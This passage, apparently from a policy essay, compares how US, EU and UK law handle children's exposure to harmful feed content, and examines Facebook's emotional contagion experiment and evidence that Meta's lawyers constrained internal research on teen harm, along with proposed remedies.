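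The European Commission has used the duty to assess risk to challenge addictive design. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the law through features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how much time children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also said TikTok's screen-time tools were easy to dismiss, which is consistent with the small effect TikTok had measured in its own test. TikTok rejected the findings and had the right to respond before any final decision.

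The law sets no numerical limit, but the Commission was evidently willing to fault TikTok for ignoring data it had on night-time use. A platform that wants to avoid the same charge now has a reason to study such data and record how it responds.

### The United Kingdom's children's codes

The Online Safety Act lists the content from which platforms must protect children. The strictest duties cover pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Platforms must use proportionate systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering it. A second group, which includes bullying, hate and serious violence, requires protection suited to a child's age. Parliament chose these categories, so a company can't narrow them by rewriting its own rules, whereas Meta could do so under the American judgment.

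The regulator, Ofcom, has written codes that explain how to comply, and the duties have applied since July 2025. A platform with a significant risk of the most harmful material should keep content likely to be of this kind out of children's recommendations. It should give the second group less prominence, and large platforms should let children say that they don't want to see more of something. Ofcom also recognises that content about depression or body shape can harm children when they see a lot of it.

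A company that follows the codes counts as having met its duties. This gives platforms certainty, but a company could install every system the codes recommend, still show children a good deal of self-harm content, and be within the law. Under the codes, larger and riskier services should set performance targets for content moderation, such as how quickly and accurately they act. Each company picks its own targets, and targets for speed and accuracy don't measure how many children saw a post before the company acted on it.

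Ofcom's separate code on illegal content comes closest to how platforms make decisions. Under the code, certain higher-risk services that test changes to their recommendations on real users should collect safety metrics that show whether a change is likely to expose people to more illegal content. This gives companies a measure of harm to consider alongside sessions and watch time, but the code doesn't specify how to weigh them against each other. An ordinary test may also be too small to detect an increase in a rare harm.

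| | What the company must examine | Required maximum for exposure | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consent judgment | Teenagers' exposure to unsuitable content, under metrics the auditor approves | None | An auditor acceptable to both Meta and the states |
| EU Digital Services Act | Systemic risks, by methods the company chooses | None | An auditor the company hires, and the Commission |
| UK Online Safety Act | Risks to children from content listed in law | None | Ofcom |

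Of the three, only the consent judgment specifically requires a company to keep measuring what teenagers see and to reduce the figure. The British codes require companies to follow a process. The European law falls between the two. It requires measures to be effective, and a regulator could cite persistently high exposure as evidence that they aren't, but the Commission would first have to show what level of exposure an effective measure ought to achieve.

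### The free speech objection

American lawmakers would struggle to copy the European approach because the First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as individuals'. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. By that reasoning, a law requiring platforms to show fewer posts about dieting would resemble a law requiring newspapers to print fewer articles about it.

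The objection also applies to measurement. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court considered that the state was forcing companies to speak on a controversial subject, since people disagree about what belongs in those categories. The same court blocked another California rule, much like Europe's risk assessment, that required companies to assess whether new features might expose children to harmful material. Critics also fear that a platform under pressure to reduce its measured level of harmful content will suppress lawful posts that resemble it, such as a teenager's account of recovering from an eating disorder.

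Supporters of regulation reply that many design rules don't depend on what a message says. A night-time block, for example, applies equally to cooking videos and political speeches. The Supreme Court also left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour, without applying any content standards. This is awkward for companies, because describing ranking as a neutral prediction of what people want makes it sound less like an editorial opinion. In September 2025, the appeals court declined to block most of California's law restricting addictive feeds for children, but it did block the part about hiding like counts, which it treated as a rule about the content of speech.

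Meta will now hide like counts from teenagers under a settlement. The main legal advantage of a settlement is that a company can agree to terms that a state might not be able to impose. But TikTok and YouTube have agreed to no such terms, and could use the First Amendment to challenge a law that imposed them.

The objection is strongest when the government picks a category and requires a company to call the content in it harmful. It is much weaker against a duty to publish accurate figures for categories the company already uses, because those figures are facts about its own product. This may partly explain why the judgment relies on Meta's rules for its definitions, although Meta can then change the definitions it is measured against. A law could reduce that risk, without choosing any categories itself, by requiring a platform that changes a definition to publish results for the same sample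 under both versions.

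## Who controls internal research and experiments on users?

The consent judgment will give an auditor access to Meta's data on what teenagers see, but the company that profits from a feed controls most other research on it. It chooses what to measure, runs the tests and decides who sees the results. Users seldom know they are in a test. Drug companies also test their own products, but a regulator must see the results before a new drug goes on sale. Platforms can usually change their ranking without showing anyone the evidence.

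### The emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from 689,003 people to see whether their friends' moods spread to them. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Kramer worked at Facebook, and Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University during the study.

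Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. For one group of randomly chosen users, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out each time the feed loaded. Another group lost negative posts in the same way. Each group had a control group that lost about as many posts, chosen at random. Since 46.8% of posts contained positive words, the right comparison for someone who lost 10% of positive posts was someone who lost 4.68% of all posts. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages.

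About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something that week. The researchers compared the share of emotional words in what they wrote:

| Posts that Facebook hid | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Some positive posts | −0.10 percentage points | +0.04 percentage points |
| Some negative posts | +0.06 percentage points | −0.07 percentage points |

These effects are tiny. The average participant wrote about 200 words, so the largest effect amounts to one fewer positive word for every five people. The two largest effects were each 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues report 0.001 for the rise in negative words, but their other statistics imply about 0.01, so the printed figure probably has an extra zero.

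The experiment also measured only what people wrote, and people may match the tone of their feed without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues reply that copying can't explain why people who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words. That is a fair point, but it relies on the two weakest results in the table. Hiding positive posts had a larger effect on how much people wrote, reducing it by 3.3%. That result would have interested Facebook, which was testing whether emotional posts were more engaging.

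### Consent and the case for testing

Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Informed consent normally means that people know what a study involves and can refuse to take part, but Facebook's users had no way to know about the experiment or opt out of it. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project was outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

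After the paper drew criticism, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Verma explained that the journal expects researchers to follow the Common Rule, the US policy for protecting people in research, but that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to. Verma still considered it a "matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

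Routine A/B tests don't require ethics review under the Common Rule, the US policy on research with human participants. The rule covers research that the federal government funds or conducts, and it defines research as work designed to add to general knowledge. A company that spends its own money to find out which version of its feed people use more meets neither condition. Many universities apply the rule more widely, so a university researcher who wanted to run the same test would usually need approval from a review board, which weighs the risks to participants before a study begins.

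A review board might have allowed the contagion experiment anyway. Boards can waive consent when the risk is minimal and asking for it is impractical. Asking might have skewed this experiment, because people who knew that Facebook was hiding their friends' cheerful posts might have written differently. But a board would probably have asked whether the sample included children and whether Facebook would tell participants about the experiment afterwards.

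Defenders of A/B tests reply that an untested change is also an experiment, only without a control group. If a new ranking makes one user in a thousand miserable, testing it on 100,000 people harms 100 of them for a few weeks. Launching it to 2 billion people without a test harms 2 million, and the company may never find out. Facebook also didn't ask users for consent to its 2018 change favouring "meaningful social interactions", which affected far more people than the contagion study.

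This is a good argument for testing any change a company might otherwise launch untested. It is weaker when the company already has reason to think one version is worse, as when Facebook left a group of users without some of its quality measures for two years. The argument also doesn't justify secrecy. A platform could publish the kinds of tests it runs, exclude children from tests likely to upset them, and let people opt out of research on mood. If a tenth of users opted out, it would still have plenty of participants, though the results might not apply to the people who opted out.

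The public learned of the experiment only because Facebook's researchers published it, so companies could draw the bad lesson that they can avoid criticism by keeping such tests secret.

### The Haugen disclosures

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave a large collection of internal documents to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the US financial regulator. They included the research on ranking and the angry reaction, as well as research on teenagers. According to The Irish Times (2026), they showed that the company had long known of ill effects on young people, especially girls struggling with their body image. The best-known finding was that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such issues.

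Haugen testified to the Senate on 5 October 2021. Mark Zuckerberg responded that it was "just not true" that the company put profit over safety and wellbeing, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026).

Haugen had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, which dealt with political misinformation and other threats to elections. Facebook broke up the team in December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, and moved its staff elsewhere. Haugen said the decision made her stop trusting the company to spend what safety required. Facebook said it had merged the team into a larger integrity group so that its work could benefit more of the company.

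Merging integrity teams can make their work more effective, because a classifier built for elections may also help with health misinformation. But a separate team has its own goals and a leader who can argue against a launch. After a merger, the same people may report to a manager who is judged on other things. Facebook has not published how often integrity staff delayed or changed a launch before and after its reorganisation, which outsiders would need to know to tell whether the merger strengthened or weakened integrity work.

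### Lawyers and research after 2021

Six current and former Meta researchers told Congress in 2025 that the company had responded to Haugen by tightening control over research. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified under oath that September. Much of their evidence concerned children using virtual reality headsets, but Sattizahn had also worked on Facebook's ranking. He says in the hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), that engineers did not look at the variables he wanted to examine to make the algorithm safer, and that they assumed the algorithm must be good if engagement rose.

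*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) describes how lawyers reviewed Meta's research on sensitive subjects at every stage. They rejected some studies because it would be "risky" for the company to have the data. They also changed research questions, ruled out some analyses and limited who could read the reports. After one study linked virtual reality to emotional harm, particularly among women, a lawyer told Sattizahn to drop every survey question about emotion or psychological wellbeing. When Sattizahn objected that this would make the harm harder to prevent, the lawyer, by his account, replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

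Meta denied that lawyers could approve or reject projects or that they edited results, and called the allegations "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". It said it had approved almost 180 studies on safety and wellbeing in virtual reality since 2022. It also said that privacy law required it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn answered that in the disputed case a mother had agreed to the interview and the researchers had recorded nothing that identified her child.

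The number of studies rules out a complete ban, which the whistleblowers had not alleged, but it doesn't show whether the studies covered harm. Meta fired Sattizahn in 2024, so he may hold a grudge, but five colleagues joined the disclosure, and they supplied thousands of pages of documents.

A judge who examined related documents found support for part of their account. Conversations between a company and its lawyers are normally confidential in court, but this privilege doesn't cover advice that a client uses to commit a crime or fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* reports that Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court applied that exception to Meta. She found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" parts of their work to reduce the company's liability. Meta disagreed and said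 "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

Williams needed only probable cause to apply the crime-fraud exception, which is far less than proof of fraud. Other courts have been more cautious. In January 2026, a federal judge in California held that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026). Business groups argued in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2026) that Williams's approach threatened routine advice on reducing the risk of lawsuits. In July, the District's appeals court declined to intervene because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", a standard that even a doubtful ruling can meet.

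### The figures missing from a presentation

The trial in Oakland, California, gave a more detailed example. In July 2023, Instagram's designers prepared a presentation on teenage safety for the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, and other leaders. Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* describes two findings from an early version. The audience for content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders was two and a half times as large among teenagers as among adults. Teenagers also viewed, at 1.5 times the adult rate, content that Instagram considered unsuitable to recommend to them.

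Such a difference would barely show in Meta's usual prevalence figures. If teenagers accounted for a tenth of views, a rate 1.5 times the adult one would raise the overall average by only 5%.

A company lawyer told staff to remove the figures to "limit" Mosseri's "exposure to this information". Daily Journal's *Instagram chief pressed on efforts to limit 'exposure' to teen safety concerns* (2026) describes messages in which employees mentioned "litigation risk" and avoiding "more facebook files", the Wall Street Journal's name for its articles on Haugen's documents.

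Mosseri testified on 25 August 2026 that this was "news to me". He said that he had not encouraged his team to hide anything and that lawyers reviewed documents for accuracy. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, said he had been surprised, because nobody had asked him to hide data from leaders before. But he had been allowed to tell the leaders the figures aloud, and the presentation linked to reports containing them. He also called the presentation the "catalyst" for Instagram's teen accounts.

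Fogu's testimony reasonably answers the charge that Instagram's leaders were not informed, but it doesn't explain why the lawyer wanted the figures removed. If the figures had been wrong, Meta would presumably have corrected the linked reports too.

Meta also chose which figures the public saw. Mosseri wrote in a blog post that more than 90% of those who used Instagram's "Take a Break" reminder kept it on, but an internal document showed that at one point only 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). Together, these figures imply that about 16 of every 1,000 teenagers kept the reminder on. Mosseri agreed in court that Meta had never disclosed the lower figure. He considered the matter moot because Instagram had made the feature the default for teenagers in late 2024, though that was after the states had sued.

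George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's wellbeing team, testified that the team had earlier asked to turn the feature on by default for younger teenagers. Managers refused because doing so would hurt "core metrics", Ortutay (2026) reports in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*. Volichenko said he was told that his team existed mainly to protect the company in future lawsuits.

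Arturo Béjar, who had helped run Instagram's 2021 survey of bad experiences, told the jury that he emailed Zuckerberg to warn that Meta was failing to understand what young users went through, and that Zuckerberg never answered. Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Did Not Make Child Safety a Priority at Meta* (2026) quotes Béjar as saying, "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months." He said that Meta rewarded employees for measures such as daily active users, and that safety was an afterthought.

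Meta argued that Béjar's opinions went beyond the scope of his work. It had also tried to bar him from testifying because he used auto-deleting messages to discuss the case with former employees, but the judge refused. Under cross-examination, Béjar agreed that his colleagues were well qualified and that none of the risks he worked on had been solved. His answers support Meta's point that the problems are hard, but they don't explain why managers rejected a default setting that Instagram later adopted. Meta settled before the trial ended, so the jury never reached a verdict.

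### When it pays not to know

Internal research creates evidence of what a company knew. If Instagram had never surveyed teenagers, the states could not have compared its public claims with the results. A company that expects lawsuits may therefore prefer not to do such research, even if its managers want to make the product safer.

In this invented example, a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a feature harms teenagers, and a study would settle the question. If the feature is harmful and stays, lawsuits will cost $200 million if the company knew and $50 million if it didn't. Removing the feature would cost $100 million in lost revenue but prevent the lawsuits. The table gives the average cost of each choice, leaving out the price of the study:

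| Choice | Knowing costs more | Ignorance costs as much as knowing | Courts can't use the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't study the feature | $25 million | $100 million | $25 million |
| Study it, and remove it if harmful | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Study it, and keep it anyway | $100 million | $100 million | $25 million |

Under the rule in the first column, a company would pay least by not looking for harm. The law falls somewhere between the two columns. A company can be negligent if it should have known about a harm, so ignorance isn't a complete defence. But proof that it did know makes deception easier to establish and can increase the damages.

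The example leaves out the benefits of research, such as finding a cheap fix or learning that a feature is harmless. These benefits evidently matter, because Meta continued its research after 2021, including a study of body image and "eating disorder adjacent" posts in the 2023–2024 school year. Fear of leaks can't explain every decision, since Meta ended Project Mercury, its study of people who left Facebook, before Haugen came forward. The evidence fits a narrower effect, in which lawyers steer research away from the questions most likely to produce damaging answers.

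### What the proposed remedies would change

A legal duty to measure harm prevents a company from choosing not to look. The consent judgment imposes this duty for one subject, and its auditor can check the work. But a regulator has to know what to ask for, and the most useful studies often begin with a question that nobody required. A company can also satisfy the letter of a duty while learning little. According to an internal document shown to jurors in Oakland, Meta sometimes complies with regulators "in the most minimal or literal way possible". Fogu said he did not remember whether he had written it.

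Some people would instead protect good-faith research from use in lawsuits. American hospitals can already analyse their mistakes in confidential safety reports that patients' lawyers generally can't obtain, although the medical records remain available. An equivalent rule for platforms would protect their analysis but not the records of what users saw.

The third column of the table shows the problem with protecting every study. The company loses nothing by doing the research, but it has no reason to remove a harmful feature, and injured users lose their best evidence. Protecting only companies that act on their findings isn't enough, because removing the feature still costs $50 million on average, while not doing the research costs $25 million. This protection works only if companies also have a duty to do the research, or if a rule makes not doing it cost them as much as doing it.

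Publishing results would make it harder for a company to quote the 90% and omit the 1.8%. Sattizahn proposes a public library of internal reports, with personal details and trade secrets removed, and outside audits of how the company handles research. He expects Meta to object that people will take findings out of context. Mosseri similarly complained in court that lawyers and reporters focus on small parts of long documents. Publishing whole reports would answer that complaint better than withholding them.

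A company that decides what to publish after seeing the results can still withhold unfavorable ones. It could avoid suspicion of doing so by registering a study's question, measures and sample size before starting, as medical researchers do with drug trials. Because 100,000 registrations a year would be too many to review, registration could be required only for tests that measure wellbeing, suspend a safety feature or deliberately include children.

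Companies can also keep control over research by outsiders. In January 2024, Meta announced a pilot with the nonprofit Center for Open Science to share Instagram data with researchers studying wellbeing. The center would choose the studies, but Meta kept the right to evaluate each request for data. The data left out the posts that people saw, so researchers could study how much teenagers used Instagram but not whether dieting videos made them feel worse. Meta says privacy requires such limits. Sattizahn replies that Meta could remove people's names and let researchers work with labelled content in a secure system.

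Independent review boards could protect participants if they had authority over company tests, which Cornell's board did not. They would need to sort tests by risk, because no committee could examine every minor design change. But if a team needed approval to test a new feed on 10,000 teenagers and not to release it to every teenager on the platform, it would have a reason to skip the test. A board that reviews tests on children should therefore also review major launches to children.

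Whistleblowers have so far revealed more about internal research than any of these remedies, but they have faced some personal consequences. Senator Chuck Grassley told the 2025 hearing that Sattizahn was rated as exceeding expectations in March 2023, raised concerns about children's privacy that October, and lost his job six months later. Grassley presented this as alleged retaliation. Stronger legal protection would help such whistleblowers, particularly if it covered reports of risks to users as well as of fraud against investors.

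But employees can disclose only what the company has recorded and let them see. Sattizahn says Meta closed off internal discussion groups after Haugen's disclosures, which made it harder for teams to share findings. Savage told the senators that she could not give them the percentage of children harmed in virtual reality because Meta had not allowed her to do the research.
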